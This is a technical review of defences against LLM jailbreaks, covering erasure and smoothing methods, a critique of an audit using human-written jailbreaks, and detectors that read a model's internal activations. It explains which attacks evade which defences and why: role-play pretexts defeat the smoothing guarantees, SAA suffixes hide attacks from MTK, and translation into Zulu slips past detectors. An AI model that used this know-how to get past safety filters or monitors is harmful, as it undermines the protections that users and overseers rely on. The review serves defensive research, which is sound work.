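*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces Erase-and-Check, which deletes text instead of garbling it. The method needs a safety filter, a model that labels a text as harmful or safe, and a maximum number d of tokens to erase. In the simplest version, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, Erase-and-Check rejects the prompt.

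Suppose someone adds a 6-token suffix to a harmful request of 16 tokens, and d is 10. The filter checks eleven texts. The whole prompt and the versions with one to five tokens erased still contain some of the suffix, which may fool the filter. The version with six tokens erased is the bare request. The remaining four are also missing part of the request. If the filter recognises the bare request as harmful, its results on the other ten texts don't matter.

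This is also the whole proof of the theorem. For a harmful request P and any suffix S of at most d tokens,

P(Erase-and-Check flags P + S) ≥ P(the filter flags P),

because one of the erased versions of P + S is P itself. Kumar and colleagues state the result as an average over a set of harmful requests. It holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it, so they could calculate the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks. They only had to test the filter on bare requests. Llama 2, with an instruction to act as a filter, recognised 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all of the 120 requests that they had kept out of its training.

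The DistilBERT filter needs the erasures to catch adversarial suffixes. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the filter directly, a 20-token suffix made it label every harmful prompt as safe. Also checking a random 30% of the erased versions raised detection back above 90%, though without a guarantee.

SmoothLLM takes a majority vote, but Erase-and-Check has to reject a prompt if even one version is flagged, because only one version may be the bare request. Each extra check therefore adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would lead it to reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and Kumar and colleagues included truncated harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training so that it would accept fragments. With up to 30 tokens erased, both filters still passed at least 97%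 of harmless prompts. But these prompts were questions written by ChatGPT on subjects such as solar energy, averaging about 15 tokens, so they are a poor guide to how the filters would handle a long email or a page of code.

A more general version of Erase-and-Check erases blocks from anywhere in the prompt. The most general version erases every set of up to d tokens, and the number of sets grows so fast with d that checking one prompt took 28 seconds at d = 6, even with the small filter.

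Erase-and-Check's proof holds only if one of the erasures leaves a text the filter recognises as harmful, normally the bare request. If a 400-token role-play has the request in the middle and the method removes up to 20 tokens from the end, every version still contains at least 380 tokens, nearly all of them role-play. The filter may well flag the whole prompt, but it would have done so without the erasures.

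Erasing more of the prompt, so that the filter checks every continuous stretch of it, would isolate a request that sits word for word in a template's slot, but it would also cause many false alarms. A 400-token prompt has 80,200 such stretches, so a filter that wrongly flags one text in 10,000 would flag, on average, eight stretches of a harmless prompt of that length. If the writer has worked the request into the story, no stretch contains it in plain form.

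When a pretext is short, Erase-and-Check may erase it and leave the bare request. However, it would also erase a real security tester's explanation that the network's owner has agreed to the test, and would then reject the tester along with the attacker.

### Semantic smoothing

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept SmoothLLM's vote but replaced the typos with rewrites by a language model. They used seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting in Markdown. A small network chooses among them for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG attacks, PAIR attacks and harmless instructions, with a reward for refusing the attacks and answering the rest correctly. It learned to choose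 summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and spelling corrections and tense changes more often for harmless prompts.

They tested several defences on Vicuna, using attacks on 50 harmful requests that had been tuned on the undefended model. The last column gives the share of answers to harmless prompts that met the prompt's requirements, such as writing only in lower case.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Requirements met |
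|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |
| Paraphrases only | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Semantic smoothing with learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Erase-and-Check stopped the most attacks here, although PAIR and AutoDAN prompts have no suffix to erase. The theorem can't explain this result, which is probably due to a strict filter having many chances to flag each prompt. That would also explain why the model met only half as many requirements on harmless prompts, which Ji and colleagues attribute to false positives. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* also reports strong protection with a large loss of helpfulness.

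Among the individual rewrites, summarising worked best against the two fluent attacks, and it is one of the least faithful. Ji and colleagues explain that a summary can leave out the fictional setting that misleads the model. A faithful paraphrase has to keep such details. If someone claims to be a locksmith and asks how to open a certain lock, for example, a good paraphrase will mention the locksmith. Even a summary may keep too much of the attack. In Ji and colleagues' example, the summary of a PAIR prompt drops the statement that crime is legal in the story's world, but keeps the character, the plot and the instruction on how to begin the answer.

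Rewriting therefore works against a pretext only if it loses part of the meaning, and the same loss may damage a harmless prompt. The learned choice eases this conflict by treating attacks and harmless prompts differently, but the network must first distinguish between them, which is the original detection problem.

An attacker can also run the search against the defended model. When Ji and colleagues did this on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests and AutoDAN on 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence. The defence helped, but both rates are far above the 2% for GCG prompts in the table.

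The rewrites also hint at how GCG suffixes work. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and 83 of the paraphrases contained a readable tactic: a request for a particular output format (25), computer code (23), a change of tone (17), role-play (10) or another language (8). In a separate test, people who saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes therefore seem to encode the same tactics that human writers use. But paraphrasing usually kept the tactic and still stopped most GCG attacks, so the tactic alone probably doesn't explain their success.

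### Self-denoised smoothing

Several of the same researchers developed a variant that masks a random share of the words in each copy of the prompt (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*). It prompts the model to fill the gaps with fluent text that keeps the meaning, then sends the restored copies back to the model for the vote. When more than 60% of the words are masked, it removes the masks instead of filling them, because guesses would change the meaning too much.

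The method has a guarantee only for text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive when an attacker may replace a limited number of words. For jailbreaks, the evidence is experimental. With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna refused all the GCG prompts and 86% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on it without the defence. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, the model refused 68% of the time, compared with 28% without the defence.

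A model cannot restore a partly deleted gibberish suffix, because nothing in the context determines the missing tokens. It fills the gaps with more sensible text, and the suffix stops working. In a role-play prompt, the 70% of words still visible largely determine the rest, so a model that is good at filling gaps will restore the character, the setting and the request. A more capable model would therefore restore the attack more faithfully.

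### An audit with human-written jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested these arguments in an audit of six defences. For each defence, they stated the condition it relies on and, before inspecting the data, predicted the results if human-written jailbreaks violate that condition. They predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often under SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing as with no defence. Under Erase-and-Check, the success rate would be the same however many tokens it erased. Under self-denoising, results would follow the model's own tendency to refuse or comply. The perplexity filter would detect almost nothing. They tested the sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, on a separate set of attacks spread over several messages.

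The single-message test used 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord servers and published datasets, along with some that the researchers wrote. They included role-plays, personas, hypothetical scenarios and rephrased requests. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation, without the extra moderation a commercial service might add. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% swaps, self-denoising used seven copies with 30% of the words masked, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

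The table gives the attack success rate for each model and defence, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
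| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defence lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points, and two raised it. The largest rise for any model was Phi-4's, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the typos SmoothLLM adds leave the role-play intact but disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal, and that this matters most for a model already close to complying. If so, more typos should raise the rate further, but they did not test this.

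They conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence, at least for single messages. The table supports this, since Qwen without any defence was safer than Granite with the best one.

### Problems with the audit

The comparison rests on less data than the means suggest. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so a defence could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse. For Phi-4 and Granite alone, the average was 40% without a defence, 43.5% under SmoothLLM, 47% under semantic smoothing, 32% under self-denoising, and 31.5% under both Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter.

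The perplexity filter detected nothing, although the last two figures look like modest protection. Pratap and colleagues mention 803 records that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered even though no score exceeded the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with zero detections. It might explain why fewer attacks succeeded, but not why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%. A filter either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it cannot make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. The same is true of Erase-and-Check, under which DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11%. Something other than the defence must have differed between the runs, perhaps the random sampling of answers, the settings or the judge's errors. If such differences can reach 11 points, SmoothLLM may not be responsible for all of Phi-4's 14-point rise.

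Phi-4's rise is also weak evidence statistically. Its p-value is about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. But the audit compares 30 combinations of model and defence with the undefended models, without correcting for the number of comparisons. A standard, cautious correction would require a p-value below 0.0017. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoising easily meets that threshold, so the clearest effect that a defence could have caused is a benefit. This figure still needs some caution, because 43 of the 600 self-denoising runs ended in errors and were excluded. A paired test would have suited the data better, since every defence was tested on the same prompts, and it might have strengthened or weakened either result.

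Erase-and-Check gave a mean of 13.16% whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 40, 118 or 198 tokens). Pratap and colleagues had predicted that the figure would not change, and they take this as confirmation that no part of the prompt is solely responsible for the attack. The figure would also stay the same if the erasures had no effect on the recorded outcome, for instance because of how the code counted successes.

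The audit may have miscounted the jailbreaks that Erase-and-Check missed. In 283 of the 1,800 Erase-and-Check records, every erased version is marked "unsafe", yet the audit counts 91 of these as missed jailbreaks. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one harmful label is enough to reject a prompt. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the defence caught these 91 attacks, and the attack success rate falls from 13.2% to 8.1%. If it describes the model's answers, the records do not show what the filter decided.

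The audit doesn't name the filter either, or report how often it flags the bare requests. Erase-and-Check runs its filter on the complete prompt as well as the shortened ones, so a better filter might have caught the same role-plays without the erasures. A miss may therefore be due to a weak filter, and it does not contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover prompts of this kind.

The 3,000 records of the perplexity test cover only 100 different prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds. A prompt's perplexity under a fixed scoring model is the same whichever chatbot receives it. The test detected none of the 100 prompts, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. It also used a token-ratio detector with windows of ten tokens, not Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, but that classifier missed human-written jailbreaks too, so the audit's result is probably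 right.

The audit's stated configuration for semantic smoothing is seven rewrites and a vote, with no mention of a trained network to choose the rewrites. It may therefore have tested a weaker version of the defence, since in the Vicuna tests by Ji and colleagues, 44% of PAIR attacks succeeded when the rewrites were random and 20% when the network chose them. The audit's sample of prompts is also fairly small. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, uses 1,000 prompts collected from real users to represent manual attacks.

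The audit's most serious omission is that Pratap and colleagues did not run GCG prompts through their versions of the defences as a control, so a faulty implementation would produce much the same results as a defence whose premise fails. Even without the audit, there is reason not to rely on the two guarantees against role-play, because both proofs assume a short suffix that a role-play lacks. Any protection beyond the guarantees has to be measured by experiment, and the tests with PAIR suggest that it can be substantial. Running GCG through the same code, repeating the undefended runs and testing the filter on the bare requests would show how much of the audit's result is due to the defences.

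## Detectors that read the model's internal state

A role-play jailbreak gets past defences that look for strange text or scramble it, because it is written in ordinary language and its meaning survives the scrambling. The model must still interpret the request to answer it. If it has learned in training which requests are harmful, its internal computations may differ between a harmful request inside a story and a harmless one, even when the story has stopped it from refusing. Since 2024, researchers have built detectors that look for this difference.

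A language model processes text in layers, typically about 30 in a small model. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Many detectors use only the activations of the prompt's last token, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from them. These detectors can therefore check a prompt before the model starts to answer. They require access to the model's internals, so a company can run them on its own model, but a customer who only sends messages to that model cannot.

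### Detectors that use gradients

A gradient measures how much a result would change if each of the numbers behind it changed slightly. During training, gradients show how to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, calculate gradients for a different purpose and leave the model unchanged. Their method has four steps:

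1. Pair the prompt with a compliant reply, such as "Sure".
2. Calculate the loss, which is high if the model finds that reply improbable.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters.
4. Compare this gradient with reference gradients from known harmful prompts, using only the "safety-critical" parameters, where harmful prompts produce similar gradients and harmless prompts do not.

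The comparison uses cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A likely reason for the similarity is that making a model comply with any harmful request means undoing much the same refusal training, whatever the request is about. With a harmless prompt there is little to undo.

GradSafe, applied to Llama 2 without further training, outperformed Llama Guard, whose developers had trained it on a large set of labelled examples. The comparison used ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

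*Gradient Cuff* (2024) uses a refusal loss, which is low when the model would refuse a prompt most of the time. The detector first rejects prompts with a low refusal loss. For the rest, it estimates how steeply the loss changes when the prompt's internal representation changes slightly. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), this gradient tends to be larger for malicious prompts than for harmless ones.

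We can picture a border between answering and refusing. A harmless question lies far from this border, but a jailbreak that only just works lies so close that a small change can bring back the refusal. SmoothLLM relies on the same fragility when it adds typos, so Gradient Cuff may share its difficulty with well-tested templates.

GradSafe and Gradient Cuff can calculate gradients for any prompt, including a role-play that someone typed by hand, so their use is not limited to gradient-based attacks. GCG is such an attack because it uses gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. It is the only one of the six attacks in *Gradient Cuff* that depends on gradients. The others are AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Base64 and translation into languages that are rare in training data. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Gradient Cuff was better at recognising human-written templates than GCG prompts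 on two of four models.

### Refusal directions and probes

Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers can treat them as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for meaningful directions. Derya and Sunar describe earlier work that found a single direction controlling refusal in each of 13 chat models. Moving the activations along this direction makes refusal more or less likely.

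*HiddenDetect* (2025) used a similar idea in a detector that needs no training, originally built for models that accept both images and text. It builds a refusal vector from words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable". At several layers, it converts the last token's activations into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, then calculates the cosine similarity between those scores and the refusal vector. It flags the prompt if the similarity is high.

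On one of the models tested in *HiddenDetect*, the refusal scores of harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful prompts had lower refusal scores than harmless ones. Reading the intermediate layers can therefore reveal a difference that is no longer visible when the model begins to answer. The weakness of this approach is that it measures the model's inclination to refuse, which a successful jailbreak works by reducing.

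A linear probe learns its direction from examples instead. It takes the activations h at one layer and calculates

p(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w · h + b)]),

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and Anthropic uses probes in deployed systems as well.

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may be something other than harm. For instance, the jailbreaks may be longer than the harmless prompts or contain more instructions. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained small classifiers on compressed activations from eight open models and found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts formed distinct groups. Similar patterns appeared across the models, including three base models that had not been trained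 to refuse, so the classifiers may partly have learned the subject or style of the prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis took a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed and skipped layers where the groups separate well. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. They do not claim that such layers cause the jailbreak.

### Nearest neighbours from layer to layer

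The detectors above depend on one direction or one set of reference gradients. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) instead records which reference prompts a new prompt resembles at every layer of the model. Zhang and colleagues built it with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, none of them jailbreaks.

At each layer, MTK sorts the references by the distance between their last-token activations and those of the new prompt. It then finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in the sorted list. If the ten nearest references of any kind are all harmless, they occupy positions 1 to 10, and the average is 5.5. If four harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, the harmless ones occupy positions 5 to 14 at best, and the average rises to at least 9.5. In general,

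average position = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ,

where k is 10 and mⱼ is the number of harmful references nearer than the j-th nearest harmless one.

Repeating this at every layer gives a list of about 30 numbers, the prompt's trajectory. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns what the trajectories of harmless prompts look like and flags unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks often start out close to the harmful references and move towards the harmless ones in deeper layers, sometimes going back and forth between the two. Harmless prompts usually stay close to the harmless references throughout.

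They compared MTK with other detectors on ten attacks. The table gives the AUROC for two of these, first human-written templates collected from the internet, then GCG prompts.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| GradSafe | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.34 / 0.88 | 0.15 / 0.60 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.86 |
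| HiddenDetect | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.95 |

Reading the model's internal state does not guarantee that a detector will catch human-written jailbreaks. MTK does almost as well on the human-written templates as on GCG. GradSafe and HiddenDetect do worse on the templates with every model, and some of their scores are below 0.5, so in those cases they tend to rate the jailbreaks as safer than harmless prompts.

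The scores of MTK's rivals may be too low, however. When Tehabsim and colleagues later ran GradSafe on the same four models and nearly the same attacks, its mean AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.95, compared with 0.38 to 0.81 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Different harmless prompts may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that a detector's setup strongly affects its score.

MTK also flagged only 2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 6% for HiddenDetect, 9% for GradSafe and 12% for Gradient Cuff. But a quarter of its harmless reference examples came from OR-Bench, the same benchmark as these test questions. Giving the other three detectors similar examples reduced their false alarm rates to between 4% and 8%, though they then caught slightly fewer attacks.

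### Separating the goal from its framing

Most human-written jailbreaks keep the harmful request and change how it is presented. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate what the user wants (the goal) from how it is presented (the framing) inside the model. A detector could then ignore the goal, which may be new to it, and check whether the framing is unusual.

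GPT-4.1 generated the training data by rewriting prompts, either to put the same goal in a new framing or to use the same framing for a new goal. This produced 6,269 prompts. A small network converts the activations from one layer into two shorter lists of numbers. Training makes the first list similar for prompts with the same goal and the second similar for prompts with the same framing. Together, the lists must also contain enough information to reconstruct the original activations, so the network cannot discard anything that is hard to classify as goal or framing.

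The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It learns the main directions in which framing varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts, then measures how much of a new prompt's framing falls outside them. It flags any prompt that scores above the 95th percentile. On eight models, the version that also selects the most informative layer correctly classified 74% to 94% of prompts, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, which looks for one "toxic" and one "jailbreak" direction.

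In a second comparison, on prompts from PAIR, FrameShield's accuracy was 92% to 97% on three models, while GradSafe's was 3% to 37% on the same models. These figures may not be comparable, because GradSafe's published figures are consistent with a test that contained only harmful prompts, where false alarms are impossible, and FrameShield's are not.

The separation is also incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, the framing accounts for 22% of the variation in the framing list and the goal for 18%, so the list reflects what the user wants almost as much as how the user presents it. Pretexts would remain a problem even if the separation were perfect, because a novelist and an attacker may use the same framing, and a detector that ignores the goal would have to treat them alike.

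### What happens inside the model during a role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined where in a prompt the signs of harm can be found. They wrote four role-play templates and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, in the same grammatical form. Comparing harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones might only have shown that the model distinguishes between topics. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The models refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but at most about 10% on average when the requests were inside the templates.

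The measurement starts with the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for their harmless partners. Let r be this difference when the models read the requests on their own, and δ the difference when the requests are inside a role-play. The share of the original signal that remains is

share = (δ · r) / (r · r),

which is 1 if the role-play leaves the signal unchanged in that direction and 0 if it removes it.

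Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this share over the tokens of the request and over the tokens just before the answer, which mark the start of the model's turn. For requests that a model had refused in plain form but answered in the role-play, 75% to 80% of the signal remained at the request in the later layers of three models, but only 9% to 14% remained just before the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26% to 30% remained just before the answer. The models thus still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but much less of this distinction reached the point where the answer starts.

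With the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests also came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, and this difference might have contributed to the drop. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

Further tests indicate that the activations at the start of the answer influence refusal. Adding back the missing difference made the models refuse again, in some settings every time, although these tests used the same requests used to calculate the difference. Later tests on separate requests also restored many refusals. But some of these edits increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma, which suggests that they make the models more likely to refuse in general more than they selectively restore the lost refusals.

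HiddenDetect and MTK both use the last token, where a successful role-play leaves the weakest signal. A probe could instead score every token, including those in the request, and use the highest score or an average over short stretches of text. It would not need to know in advance which part of the prompt contains the request.

As with Erase-and-Check, the extra checks would bring more false alarms. The study also measured averages over groups of requests and did not build a detector, so it does not show how many individual jailbreaks such a probe would catch. A weak signal at the last token may still be useful. MTK recognises most human-written templates from that position, perhaps because it combines information from all layers.

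### Thresholds set on real users' messages

Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most informative test of internal detectors so far. They tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect, a linear probe and a windowed perplexity filter on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, using twelve attack families that range from human-written templates to GCG. The probe learned from the same 1,600 reference prompts as MTK, none of which were jailbreaks.

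Much of the difference from earlier results comes from how the thresholds were set. Dolly, a set of tidy instructions written for training chatbots, is a common source of harmless prompts. For MTK, a threshold that flags 5% of Dolly prompts flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly flagged more than 5% of harmless messages in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Real users' messages are more varied than Dolly's instructions, and these detectors score them as more like attacks. A calibration set of the same size from ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate, so the small number of Dolly prompts does not explain the high false-positive rates.

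Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead of Dolly lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught 96.5% of attacks on average but flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat's harmless messages, a problem that testing false positives only on Dolly would have missed. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 57% and flagged 5.4%.

MTK's detection rates vary widely around the average from one attack family to another. The table shows them with the ToxicChat threshold, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. SAA, like PRS, is a template with an optimised suffix. In the two persuasion families, a language model rewrote the requests to make them more convincing.

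| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates from the internet | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| Persuasion, written by GPT-4 | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| Persuasion, written by Llama 2 | 24% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| PAIR | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| GCG | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
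| SAA | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |

MTK does well on the human-written templates, which perplexity filters miss. This is the best evidence for internal detectors, although the sample had only 80 such templates, all public. MTK does less well on persuasion, another tactic human writers use, and on two models it misses nearly all the translated requests.

MTK's worst results are for SAA, an optimised attack. To find out why, Tehabsim and colleagues built a larger set with 850 different requests and ran it with and without SAA's suffixes. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts with the suffixes and 97% without them. On Llama 2, the figures were 11% and 94%. The suffix therefore hides the attack from MTK, but it is easy to find in the text. The windowed perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the models and a quarter of them on Vicuna. The two kinds of detector miss different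 attacks, which is a good reason to use both.

The next table gives the average detection rate over the twelve families at a stricter nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
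| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No internal detector averages above 42%. The linear probe, the simplest of the four, performs best on three models, while MTK does no better than the perplexity filter on Llama 2. The exact order is uncertain because the calibration set contained only about 1,000 messages. Around ten of them determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and actual rates ranged from 0.4% to 2%. Tehabsim and colleagues also adapted GradSafe to three of the models and HiddenDetect to all of them, and they do not intend the figures as a ranking.

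The detection rates cover all attack prompts, including those that fail. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and only three contained harmful information that someone could act on, so an undetected prompt is often a failed attack. However, the attacks were all taken from published work, and none were tailored to the detectors. Attackers who know how an internal detector works can often optimise their prompts to evade it.

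### How a high AUROC can hide a detection rate near zero

MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA prompts on Llama 3 but detects only 0.2% of them. This can happen when a small share of harmless messages score higher than the attacks. Suppose 80 of 1,000 harmless messages score higher than every attack and the other 920 score lower than every attack. A randomly chosen attack then scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate flags the 50 highest-scoring harmless messages, and every attack scores below it, so the detection rate is zero.

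The same point follows from another way to define the measure. AUROC is the average of the detection rate over all possible false-positive rates,

AUROC = ∫ D(f) df, from f = 0 to f = 1,

where D(f) is the detection rate at the false-positive rate f. The range from 0 to 5% makes up only a twentieth of this average. A detector that catches nothing in that range can still have an AUROC of 0.95 if it catches everything beyond it. If it catches nothing up to 1%, its AUROC can be as high as 0.99.

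Real results come close to this extreme. For SAA on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate rises from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attack prompts have very similar scores, all just below the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold takes the detector from catching almost none of them to catching all of them. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% on at least one sizeable attack family. Without SAA, the count falls to nine, and in eight of those the missed families include translation into Zulu.

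HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 is 0.09, meaning that it nearly always rates these attacks as safer than harmless messages, so changing the threshold would not help. By contrast, a different threshold would let MTK catch SAA on Llama 2 if a few more false alarms were acceptable.

### Changing the reference prompts

A natural response to a missed attack is to add examples of it to the detector's references. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test, and set the threshold again. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests.

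On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% with the SAA-shaped references and did not change with the control. Average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Vicuna, detection of SAA also rose, from about 1% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. But on Mistral both fell, from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% on average for the other families.

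MTK's similarity measure helps explain this. On the three models where MTK misses SAA, SAA prompts have fewer harmful references among their neighbours than harmless messages do, so MTK rates them as less harmful. Adding SAA-shaped references supplies the missing harmful neighbours, but it also changes the neighbours of all other prompts, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold.

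With the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which references were randomly drawn from the same sources. The 100% in the table above comes from the random seed in the published code. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the published seeds with about 50 alternatives and found that, by average AUROC, the published seed ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but these single-seed results evidently overstate the performance someone should expect when building the detector afresh.

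### Training on one kind of attack and testing on others

The results for MTK suggest that coverage depends heavily on the examples a defence starts from. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different result for a defence that changes the model's internal state instead of scoring it. The defence adjusts attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. It selects a fifth of the heads and learns to multiply the output of each by a factor between 1/5 and 5, depending on the prompt. It is trained to make the model refuse harmful prompts and to leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

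In one experiment, it learned from only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were all of one type, either plain requests, human-written jailbreaks or GCG prompts. The table shows the share of attacks the models then rejected, averaged over five models.

| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks rejected | GCG prompts rejected | Average over nine test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
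| None (undefended model) | 57% | 70% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests | 94% | 96% | 96.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 99% | 98% | 98.3% |
| GCG prompts | 94% | 98% | 97.2% |

A defence trained only on GCG attacks rejected 94% of human-written jailbreaks, and training on plain harmful requests without any jailbreak worked about as well. This supports the idea that different attacks leave some common trace of the harmful request inside the model, and that a defence can amplify this trace even when it wasn't trained on the attack.

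The result is consistent with the tests of MTK, because the conditions were easier. Six of the nine test sets consist of strings found using gradients, and neither SAA nor translation is among them. The ordinary harmless prompts came from a set of tidy instructions similar to Dolly, not from real users. With the defence, the models helped with 97% to 98.5% of these prompts, depending on the training examples, compared with 99% without it. They also wrongly refused 10% to 11% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

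Results from 15 harmful examples can also be erratic. When Obidov and colleagues trained with five of each kind, DeepSeek 7B rejected 73% of the human-written jailbreaks, fewer than it did after training on any single kind. A mixture should have been at least as informative, so chance in which examples were included probably explains part of the difference.

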